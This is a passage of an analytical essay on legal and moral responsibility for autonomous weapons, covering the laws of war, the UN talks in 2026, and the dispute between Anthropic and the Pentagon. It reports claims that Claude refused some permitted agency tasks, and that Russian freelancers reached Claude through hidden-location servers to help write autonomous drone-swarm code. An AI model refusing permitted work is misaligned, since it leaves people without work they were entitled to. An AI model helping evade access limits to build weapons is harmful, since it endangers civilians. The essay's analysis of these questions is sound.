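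The developers' share of the responsibility is less certain. Anyone who taught the software to recognise petrol stations could hardly have been surprised that it attacked one. But different engineers may have written the code that failed to steer around the building, and their responsibility depends partly on whether they knew of the fault and kept quiet.

The public doesn't know the names of most of these people, but that doesn't create a responsibility gap, any more than an unsolved murder does. The problem is closer to a failure of public accountability, since Russia has given the families no explanation. Governments have also refused to explain ordinary bombings.

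### The gap that could remain

A real gap requires quite different facts. Suppose an army tests its drone on recent pictures from the region and finds very few errors. The army watches a road for two days and sees only military traffic. An officer then launches the drone for ten minutes. A clearly marked ambulance turns onto the road in full daylight, and the drone attacks it. Later tests show that the model scored the ambulance as a missile launcher because of a certain combination of roof equipment and shadow, which no reasonable test would have included.

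On Himmelreich's definition, a responsibility gap exists only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. If smoke had hidden the ambulance's markings, we might excuse a soldier who fired on it, and the drone's mistake would be an ordinary accident of war. But a soldier who fired on this ambulance in daylight would bear serious responsibility. The gap is therefore limited to mistakes that a careful person would not have made and that careful testing would not have found. Trained models are especially prone to these mistakes because they can rely on features of an image that people ignore.

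The army used the drone where it might have used a soldier, and the soldier would have recognised an ambulance. Someone who thinks the drone is no more of an agent than a thermostat could still call its failure to do so a malfunction, but it differs from a brake failure because brakes don't replace anybody's judgment about whom to hit.

Even here, the officer has to explain why she launched the drone, and the army may owe the victims compensation, but nobody is to blame for the strike. This would support Sparrow's argument for a prohibition if most wrongful strikes were like this one, because he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. The support would be much weaker if most came from careless launches and poor testing.

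The excuse also wouldn't cover a repeat of the error. Once the army knows about the ambulance, launching the same model again without a correction would be reckless. Researchers have shown that some models perform badly in unfamiliar places, so an army that never tested its drone in the region can't claim that nobody could have known. To show that the attack on the ambulance was a freak failure and not its own negligence, the army would need records of what it tested, what limits it set and who approved the launch.

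## Who is legally responsible, and whether the law treats these systems as tools

Perhaps nobody deserves moral blame for the imagined drone attack on a clearly marked ambulance. A court would decide only whether someone had proved that a person or a state broke a particular rule. The legal and moral answers can differ. A state may owe compensation even if nobody in its army did anything shameful, and judges may have to acquit an officer who took a terrible risk.

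### Duties for people, not for weapons

The laws of war impose duties, such as checking targets and avoiding excessive civilian harm, on people, states and armed groups. The US Defense Department says in its law-of-war manual that these rules impose no obligations on weapons, and that inanimate objects couldn't take on obligations anyway.

Governments also have to treat these systems as weapons when they acquire them. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. This kind of review applies to drones and new shells alike, but not to human recruits.

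The review fits trained models poorly, though. If developers retrain a model a month after the review, it isn't clear whether they have made a new weapon that needs another review. American and French delegates listed the review of modified systems among the topics that government experts had left unresolved, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript of a September 2026 meeting.

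Since the weapon itself can't be liable, a victim or a prosecutor has to pursue somebody else:

| Who | What somebody has to prove | Where autonomy makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| The state | That the attack was its own and broke a rule | A machine's mistake may break no rule if people took proper care |
| The person who launched the attack | That he or she intended to attack civilians or, in some courts, was reckless | Nobody had the victim in mind |
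| The commander | That subordinates committed crimes which he or she knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | A machine can't commit a crime |

### The state

International law treats what a state's army does as the conduct of the state. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, argue that a state is therefore responsible for an autonomous cyber weapon that its military command deploys, no matter who or what carried out the act. The same reasoning applies to drones, so if Russian soldiers launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia, Russia can't disown the strike by saying that software chose the propane tanks.

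Other writers often rely on a different rule, which makes a state responsible for private groups it controls. Malik and colleagues warn that this rule is much harder to satisfy. The International Court of Justice applied it in 1986, after Nicaragua sued the United States over the Contra rebels. The judges held that financing and equipping the rebels, and even selecting their targets, did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' crimes. But they also held the United States responsible for mines that agents it paid had laid in Nicaraguan ports, although nobody had chosen which ships would hit them. So a government that gives autonomous drones to a militia may escape responsibility more easily than one whose own soldiers launch them.

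A state is legally responsible for an attack only if the attack was its own and also broke a rule. Under the laws of war, soldiers who did what they feasibly could to check a target and reasonably believed that it was military haven't violated the rule against attacking civilians, even if they were wrong. An army could defend the strike on the ambulance by showing that it had tested the drone and watched the road for two days.

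It is unclear whether that defence should succeed. No reasonable soldier would have mistaken the ambulance for a missile launcher, but the people who launched the drone may have been reasonable in trusting it. If judges consider only whether those people acted reasonably, and find that they did, the state has broken no rule and owes the victims nothing.

Victims also need somewhere to bring a claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and Eritrea and Ethiopia had to agree to set up the commission that heard their claims about landmines. Relatives of the people killed in Zaporizhzhia may be able to use the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe created in 2023. It records claims for harm from Russia's unlawful acts against Ukraine but doesn't pay them. The invasion itself was unlawful, so a claim shouldn't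 depend on how the drone picked its target.

### The person who launches the attack

The treaty that founded the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under that treaty, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have taken such knowledge to require near certainty, so knowing about a risk isn't enough.

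Suppose an officer sends a drone along a road, knowing that about half the vehicles it will flag are civilian, and it destroys a bread lorry. Most people would call her reckless, but the court would probably have to acquit her of attacking civilians, because she didn't want to hit a civilian and wasn't nearly certain that she would.

The standard gives an odd result for the general who orders 500 flights, each with a 1 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. He can be almost certain that at least one flight will hit one, so his knowledge is closer to legal intent than hers, although each of his flights is 50 times safer. He could still argue that civilians were never the object of his attack. A prosecutor might then charge him with a different crime, launching an attack knowing that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. But the expected loss of five civilian vehicles may not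 be clearly excessive if the other flights destroyed hundreds of army lorries.

Marta Bo, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, explains in her reply to Heller that accidents involving military AI fall outside the definitions of war crimes when nobody had the required intent or knowledge. Heller answers that the same is true when a soldier kills civilians by mistake. In his view, autonomous weapons create a problem only if they leave a larger gap in accountability than human soldiers do.

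The US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 supports Heller's comparison. An American gunship fired on the hospital, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building. The US military disciplined 16 people but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

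Bo agrees that the gap already exists and thinks it is wider than Heller describes, but she denies that anyone has to accept it as inevitable. A wrongful strike often results from a series of linked errors by people and machines, so she doubts that anyone can count human and machine errors separately and compare them, as Heller suggests. She wants the law of war crimes to deal with errors across the whole system, including those of its programmers, and thinks its main principles need rethinking to do so.

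Errors shared among several people explain such strikes better than a contest between soldiers and machines does, but they are harder to prosecute because criminal courts convict individuals. If a programmer, a tester and an officer were each slightly careless, their combined errors don't establish the intent that each of them lacked.

Heller's comparison also leaves out how investigators find out whether a mistake was honest. After Kunduz, they could ask the crew what it had seen and why it fired. When a drone without a radio link attacks, nobody sees the target. Malik and colleagues describe a related problem, "temporal displacement", in which a commander authorises the weapon well before it strikes and can later disclaim knowledge of what it did. Investigators then have to work from test results and launch orders, which the army itself holds.

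### Reckless attacks and unreliable weapons

Some courts have accepted less than near certainty. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. It also convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rocket attacks on Zagreb in May 1995 that killed seven people. His forces fired the Orkan, an unguided rocket full of bomblets, from so far away that it could not hit a specific target. The judges treated his choice of that weapon to attack a crowded city as part of the evidence that he had wilfully attacked civilians.

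This precedent could matter for autonomous weapons. An officer who releases an untested drone over a busy town has also chosen a weapon that she can't rely on to hit only military targets. But Martić had publicly threatened to attack Zagreb, so the judges had evidence of his intentions beyond his choice of weapon.

A later case shows how hard it is to infer intent from errors. Judges at the same tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina partly because many of his army's shells landed more than 200 metres from any military target. On appeal, the tribunal found no adequate basis for the 200-metre limit and overturned his convictions by three votes to two. A prosecutor who relied on a drone's error rate would face the same difficulty, because somebody would have to establish what rate a careful commander would accept in that place and with that mix of traffic.

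Intent is easier to prove when people chose the place to strike. In 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network, without needing to know who had programmed each missile. In Zaporizhzhia, too, the operators chose the petrol station. If a prosecutor could identify them, the main dispute would be whether the station was a military target and, if it wasn't, whether they knew that.

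### The commander

Command responsibility makes commanders liable when they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. It looks like a natural solution because it doesn't require the commander to have wanted the crime. Under the International Criminal Court's treaty, it is enough that a military commander should have known about the crime.

The doctrine of command responsibility fits badly when the "subordinate" is a drone. It requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a drone can't form the intent that makes a killing criminal. A commander also can't punish a drone or hand it over to prosecutors, as the doctrine expects of commanders who learn of a crime too late to prevent it. Treating the drone as a soldier would therefore require new law, and it is simpler to say that the commander used a weapon.

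Malik and colleagues point out that even if judges stretched the doctrine of command responsibility, they would have to decide what the commander should have known. In the 2004 case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, the Yugoslav tribunal's appeal judges rejected a negligence standard. They required that information putting the commander on notice of crimes was actually available to him. Knowing what a weapon might do isn't the same as having such information, and a fast autonomous weapon may give no warning before its first wrongful strike. The International Criminal Court's standard is broader, so Malik and colleagues don't rule out a conviction there.

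They also quote the judges' remark that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough. But the judges were discussing ordering a crime, a separate basis for liability that they said requires awareness of a substantial likelihood that a crime will follow. That test could suit a general who orders troops to release drones over a town after reading test reports that predict many civilian deaths. A prosecutor would still have to show that the release was a crime, which the deaths alone would not prove.

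Command responsibility applies as usual when the subordinate is a person. If a captain deliberately sends drones to attack a market and the colonel hears of it but does nothing, the colonel may be liable. The drones' autonomy doesn't help the colonel, because the captain committed the crime.

### Making states pay without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof, the law professor who wrote about targeting mistakes in Iran, proposed a different remedy in a 2016 article on "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which somebody owes compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. She argued that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Nobody could then be convicted of a crime, so she argued that the state that used the weapon should have to pay. Malik and colleagues describe this as addressing the problem of intent by holding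 the state responsible instead of individuals.

Crootof compared the proposal to what happened after the Industrial Revolution, when injuries from factories and railways helped to produce modern tort law. A 1972 treaty set a precedent between states by making a state that launches a satellite liable for damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. This kind of liability doesn't depend on identifying a person at fault or deciding whether the machine made a choice. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

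Such a rule would help the victims of the ambulance strike. It would also give armies a financial reason to test their drones, because a state would pay for mistakes that no individual could fairly be punished for. By contrast, after Kunduz the United States made voluntary condolence payments of about $6,000 for each person killed, without accepting legal liability.

The proposal has two weaknesses. First, it is unclear what would count as a wrongful strike, since a soldier's reasonable mistake often breaks no rule. Crootof's supporters would have to count a machine's mistake as wrongful even if the people involved were careful, or the scheme would exclude the hardest cases. Second, a rich state might treat compensation as a routine expense. Criminal trials would still be needed for officers who knew that a drone was unfit for use in a town and launched it anyway.

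### The British view that there is no gap

The British government doesn't think new law is needed. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, quoted in *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, it said that "there is no gap in the application of IHL in respect to autonomy". IHL is international humanitarian law, or the laws of war. Britain called it "technologically-agnostic", meaning that the rules cover a weapon whatever technology it uses, and noted that they already regulate how states develop and buy weapons.

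Britain seems right that the law applies to autonomous weapons. The officer on the bakery road has the same duty to check her target whether she uses a drone or a rifle. But a rule can apply to an attack without making anyone liable for it. The ban on attacking civilians applied at Kunduz, and no criminal trial followed. Britain's argument answers the view that autonomous weapons operate outside the law, but not Bo's and Crootof's complaint about what happens after a wrongful strike.

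Britain hasn't always thought the general rules were enough. They already applied to landmines when it joined the 1997 ban.

### The text that experts agreed in September 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members and separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2021, most members wanted to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking this.

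Governments have found it much easier to agree that accountability can't be transferred to machines, a principle they endorsed in 2019. The expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, repeats the principle and adds that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons "at all times". Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, also welcomed it in *Box V* (2026), its March statement to the group.

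The principle rules out blaming the machine, but it doesn't determine which person is responsible, or whether anyone is. A government could accept it and still find, as the American military did after Kunduz, that nobody had committed a crime.

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the elements describe the weapons, confirm that the laws of war apply, and require human control and judgment to ensure compliance. They also include measures on reducing risks and on accountability.

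The chair recorded one understanding that could make cases easier to prove. According to a United Nations transcript, whether a system fits the description of these weapons depends on what it can do, not on its main function or the purpose it was designed for. If a Kargu-2 can select its own targets, it fits the description on this reading, even if its maker insists that operators always press a button. Investigators would still need to know what happened in a particular attack before they could blame anyone for it.

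The final text was weaker than earlier drafts. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing The Washington Post, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day. They removed a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack, along with language requiring the weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable". Human Rights Watch said that references to explainability and traceability were also removed. These two matter most for liability, because without a traceable record, investigators may be unable to show which model picked a target or who had approved its use.

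Even the remaining language may not add much. A country could accept all of it without changing any of its weapons if it reads the text as Türkiye does. Türkiye told the group that "must" in the text only reflects obligations that states already have, and that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant human control.

### What the November conference decided

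By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. On 21 November, the convention's review conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

That wording came after the proposal had been weakened several times. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposal for a binding protocol by 2028 first became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about two in the morning, governments would still negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate"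 and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches news agency reports.

The experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding protocol was "not closed", Anews reported. The Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest.

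Supporters of a treaty wanted much more, and wanted it sooner. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* lists seven countries that proposed negotiations before the conference: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria argued that different national interpretations could undermine the law and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. South Africa and Switzerland made similar arguments, and Switzerland said it was open to combining binding rules with political commitments.

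Russia's main argument was close to Britain's. Its delegate told the September meeting that the laws of war already apply in full and that he saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. India worried about stigmatising new technology and wanted more time for discussion. The United States asked for several more years of detailed work on how existing rules apply, with separate groups of legal and technical experts.

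Accounts of the American role in November differ. Løvold blames both Washington and Moscow. According to RBC-Ukraine's account of a Guardian report, diplomats said that Russia had deliberately dragged out the talks while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. The same report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, and China and Ukraine among those supporting or open to a new protocol. However, France's delegate had said in September that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, though he didn't say that it had to be binding.

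Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty wouldn't bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, but it would bind many countries that might buy or host these weapons. South Africa, India and South Korea have warned against splitting the talks this way.

### American policy in 2026

The United States already has its own rules in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is flexible because, as American officials have explained, no single level suits every weapon and situation. The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each target, so a crew that switches a ship's gun to automatic because missiles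 are approaching may already have exercised enough judgment.

The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. Breaking it isn't in itself a war crime, though a soldier who did so might face discipline.

Several documents in 2026 have pushed the military towards more autonomy. The April targeting document described by NDTV warned that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also called for unambiguous ethical guidelines but didn't supply any. On 5 June, President Trump issued a memorandum to speed up the use of AI in national security. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration and named accountability as one of its four pillars. That pillar covered censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but not who is responsible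 for a wrongful strike.

The June memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes its instruction that AI systems should "respect the chain of command". That could mean a person must be involved at every important step, or only that a drone must stay within the orders somebody gave before launch.

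The Pentagon has since concentrated on organisation and purchasing. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). The next day, the army told its staff to speed up work on autonomous weapons and vehicles so that troops could have them by the 2028 budget year. The president can create the command, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate defence bill would authorise a similar command, though in October the House had no matching provision. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the next steps.

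None of these plans changes who is liable for a strike. The 2023 directive, which calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment, still appears to be in force in December 2026. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, and the later announcements about the command don't replace it.

### Do special rules imply a new kind of thing?

Someone who thinks these systems are more than tools might cite all this diplomacy as evidence, arguing that governments wouldn't spend more than a decade on ordinary tools. They could add that no protocol on incendiary weapons requires human judgment in choosing each target, since napalm doesn't select targets.

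Having special rules for autonomous weapons would not by itself mean that the law treats them as decision-makers, since such rules are common for objects that nobody regards that way. Satellites, for example, have their own liability treaty because they can fall on anyone. The proposed rules for autonomous weapons, like those on mines, place extra duties on the people who use the weapon.

The principle that accountability can't be transferred to machines is also part of the view that these systems are tools. If governments thought a drone could be a legal agent, they would have to consider what share of responsibility it should bear, and no delegation has proposed that.

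Lawmakers could make a drone a legal person, since the law already treats companies as persons. But a company has money that a court can take and directors with a reason to protect it. A drone has neither, so making it liable would leave victims with a defendant that can't pay and might give the state an excuse not to pay them either. The strongest argument for new law is that the existing rules sometimes leave nobody to pay or stand trial, and Crootof's proposal addresses that by making the state liable for a dangerous weapon.

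## Whether makers of AI stand where makers of programming languages stand

A drone can't pay compensation, but the companies that supplied its software and its computer often can. Few people would think of suing the designers of C++, the language the imaginary workshop used to program all three of its drones. Anyone who compares AI to a programming language would presumably excuse the makers of AI models too, so it matters why the designers of C++ are excused.

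### Why nobody blames the language

The same loops and arithmetic can steer a drone or calculate wages, so the designers of a programming language couldn't remove the features that military programs use without ruining the language for everyone else. They also don't know who is using it, because a compiler normally runs on the programmer's own computer. The user writes the harmful part, which in the workshop's rule-based drone was an instruction to attack anything warm and about as long as a truck.

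A supplier can be guilty of a crime committed with its product even if the product also has ordinary uses. In 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that had supplied Zyklon B, a pesticide, to Auschwitz. Prosecutors argued that the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy knew the SS was murdering people with it, and the court convicted both. It acquitted the third man, a technician, after its legal adviser said that he could not be guilty, whatever he knew, if he had no influence over the supply.

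The case shows that knowledge and control can make a supplier responsible even when the product is general and somebody else does the killing, though no software company in this debate is accused of anything comparable. The size of the contribution also matters, and a firm that sells an army a finished target profile contributes more to a strike than one that sells it screwdrivers. The designers of C++ have almost no knowledge of a particular drone, no control over it and no part in choosing its targets.

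### Licences that restrict what users may do

Software makers can try to forbid military use in their licences, the terms on which they let people copy and run their work. But the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, doesn't accept licences that bar people from using a program in a particular field. Its examples are business and genetic research, but the rule also prevents licences from excluding weapons makers.

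The rule has a practical purpose. A large program may combine code from hundreds of authors, and if one excluded armies, another oil companies and another abortion clinics, hardly anyone could be sure they were allowed to use the result. The rule limits only what a licence may forbid, so authors may still be responsible for what users do. Authors who follow it give up one means of control, which is harder to justify for a routine that finds tanks than for one that finds edges in photographs.

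Some software makers restrict how people use their work. In 2002, the American programmer Douglas Crockford released software on the condition that people use it "for Good, not Evil". He later said that IBM had asked for an exemption, and that he gave the company permission to use it for evil. Meta's terms for Llama, a family of language models that people can download and run themselves, were more specific and ruled out military uses. In 2024, news emerged that researchers linked to China's army had nevertheless adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Days later, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

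A licence therefore gives developers little control once a model is on other people's computers. Joseph Redmon, who created the YOLO object detector, went further and stopped doing computer-vision research, citing its military uses and threats to privacy. Other developers kept releasing new versions of YOLO.

### Which excuses a general-purpose model leaves its maker

Generality still applies. Anthropic's Claude, for example, can write a payroll program in the morning and summarise intelligence reports in the afternoon.

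The user of an AI model writes less of the harmful part than the user of a programming language does. The user still chooses the purpose, but the model can supply much of the method. A C++ programmer has to know how to make a drone follow a moving vehicle before the compiler is of any use. Someone using Claude can ask for that software in ordinary sentences and, unless the model refuses, get code that may work.

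How much a maker knows about the use of its model depends on where the model runs. If it runs on servers that the maker can monitor, the maker can look for signs of weapons work and close accounts. But some customers have agreements that stop the provider from keeping records of their requests, and a maker may see very little of how its model is used on a classified military network. If the model can be downloaded, its maker knows nearly as little about what people do with it as the designers of C++ know about what people do with the language.

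A company that holds records of weapons work but hasn't read them falls between the language designer, who has no records, and an engineering firm, whose own staff would have done the work. Its ignorance is an excuse only if it had no duty to check them. Reading every conversation would be a serious invasion of privacy, but it seems reasonable to expect some automated screening from a company that forbids weapons work and sells a product capable of it.

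A maker that can't see how its model is used still has some control over it, because it trained the model. Ada's compiler catches some programming mistakes but will accept code that attacks ambulances, whereas a model's maker can train it to refuse such a request. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (Mondaq, 2026), a legal summary of a court case about Claude, reports that the judges thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery.

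### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

That case arose from a dispute over which uses a supplier may refuse. The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) first used Claude for military operations in 2024, according to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In autumn 2025, the department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, an internal platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). Anthropic later told the court that it had agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

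On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to accept the department's wording. Amodei refused two days later.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's leading models are not reliable enough to power them and that the guardrails needed for proper oversight don't exist yet, but he did not argue that such weapons are wrong in themselves. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability. He objected to mass surveillance more on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values.

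A manufacturer that thinks its crane can't safely lift 20 tonnes normally puts a warning on the crane and lets the customer decide how to use it. American law encourages this for military equipment. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a manufacturer can defend itself against a claim over a faulty design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. Anthropic could have sold Claude with a similar warning.

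The best reason for refusing instead is that the civilians near a target never accepted the risk, whereas an army can accept it on behalf of its own soldiers. Amodei said, more narrowly, that Anthropic would not knowingly provide a product that puts "America's warfighters and civilians at risk".

The Pentagon's case was about who should make military decisions. O'Brien (2026), in *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*, quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Unlike a company's executives, the government answers to courts and voters for how it fights. Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

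Parnell also said the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the military would have given up little by accepting Anthropic's restriction. But the phrase excludes less than it seems to, because a drone that chooses which lorry to hit still has human involvement if a soldier launches it.

The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation and that this would lead to deaths. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it had some evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible operation would violate its terms. The worry is serious because a model trained to refuse the two uses a contract forbids may also refuse some permitted ones,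 much as a detector trained to find army lorries will flag some bakery vans. A mistaken refusal can still surprise a soldier who has planned around the written restrictions.

In effect, the Pentagon wanted Claude to be like a programming language, which doesn't restrict what people write in it. But a model that never refuses may still be unfit for some lawful tasks. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said large language models were not ready for use in fully autonomous weapons. He had been less sympathetic in 2018, when employees' protests led Google to leave Maven.

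### The question about incoming missiles

The Pentagon and Anthropic had already clashed over a hypothetical case in early December 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Albergotti (2026) reports conflicting accounts of the answer in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence.

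Michael had reason to be alarmed if the administration's version is right, because nobody could negotiate with a supplier in the minutes before a missile hit. But if Anthropic's version is right, the two sides never disagreed about missile defence.

Missile defence is also the easiest case for letting software select targets, as ship-defence guns already do. A supplier could consistently let its model help to stop missiles and refuse to let it search a town for lorries. But the limits of such exceptions are hard to define. The supplier and customer would have to agree in the contract whether "missile defence" includes attacking the launcher, which may have a crew and be parked in a village.

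### The supply-chain designation and the courts

On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude's use in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Amodei had pointed out that the Pentagon was also threatening to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic remove its restrictions. The Pentagon was thus threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

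The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently blocked the first designation on 27 August. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's evidence as "slim". Huamani (2026) reported that Lin found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, though MeriTalk noted that she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. She had made a similar point in March, writing that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*).

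On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law before Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary", as Mondaq explains, while the law before the appeals court covers manipulation by "any person". The majority said that it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

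The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse argued from the court's record since 2018 that it would probably agree to a rehearing (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

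The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said the company's terms rule out "weapons development" and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those terms would be much broader than the two restrictions Anthropic says it kept. The difference matters because writing a weapon's software and choosing its targets are separate jobs.

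Both courts decided how the government may treat a supplier that refuses to let its model select targets, not whether the supplier ought to refuse. But the appeals court relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and nobody could make a similar finding about C++.

### Attack-drone software written with Claude

A small team in Russia was using Claude to build a fully autonomous weapon while Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude in such weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes the project, which was called "DronDoc" or "Serafim" and began in mid-May. The developers, probably freelancers, wanted a swarm of small drones that explode on their targets. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so they reached it through rented servers that hid their location.

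The developers worked in Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and tests software and saves it into the user's files. It helped them build the code that coordinates the swarm, the camera guidance that steers a drone to its target, and a module for locating enemy drone operators. They also trained a detector on Ukrainian combat footage that they had sorted into "enemy" and "friendly".

In this project, Claude was a programming aid and selected no target. A separate small language model, not Claude, would run on the drones and choose whether to attack, observe or return to base. Anthropic says the onboard model could select targets, including a "person" category, and order the detonation without a human in the loop.

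The developers tested the system in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Tom's Hardware reports in *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* that it is unclear whether they ever tried it in the field. Anthropic thinks they were not a Russian state entity, and it could not verify their claims of government funding.

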